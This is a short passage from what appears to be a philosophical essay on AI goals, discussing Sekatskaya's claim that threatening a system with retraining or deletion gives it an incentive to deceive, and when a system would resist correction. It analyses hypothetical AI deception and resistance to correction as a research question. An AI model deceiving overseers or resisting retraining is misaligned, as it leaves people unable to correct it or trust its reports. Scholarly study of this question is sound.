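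Sekatskaya draws the opposite practical lesson. She thinks threatening a system with retraining or deletion gives it an incentive to deceive, and she recommends a mutually beneficial arrangement modelled on a social contract. Her prediction about deception could be right even if the system's goals are derivative, since an assigned goal can also give a system grounds to avoid interference. To predict whether a system will resist correction, it is more useful to know which goal guides its plans, how far ahead it plans, and whether correction would hinder that goal than to know whether the goal is derivative.
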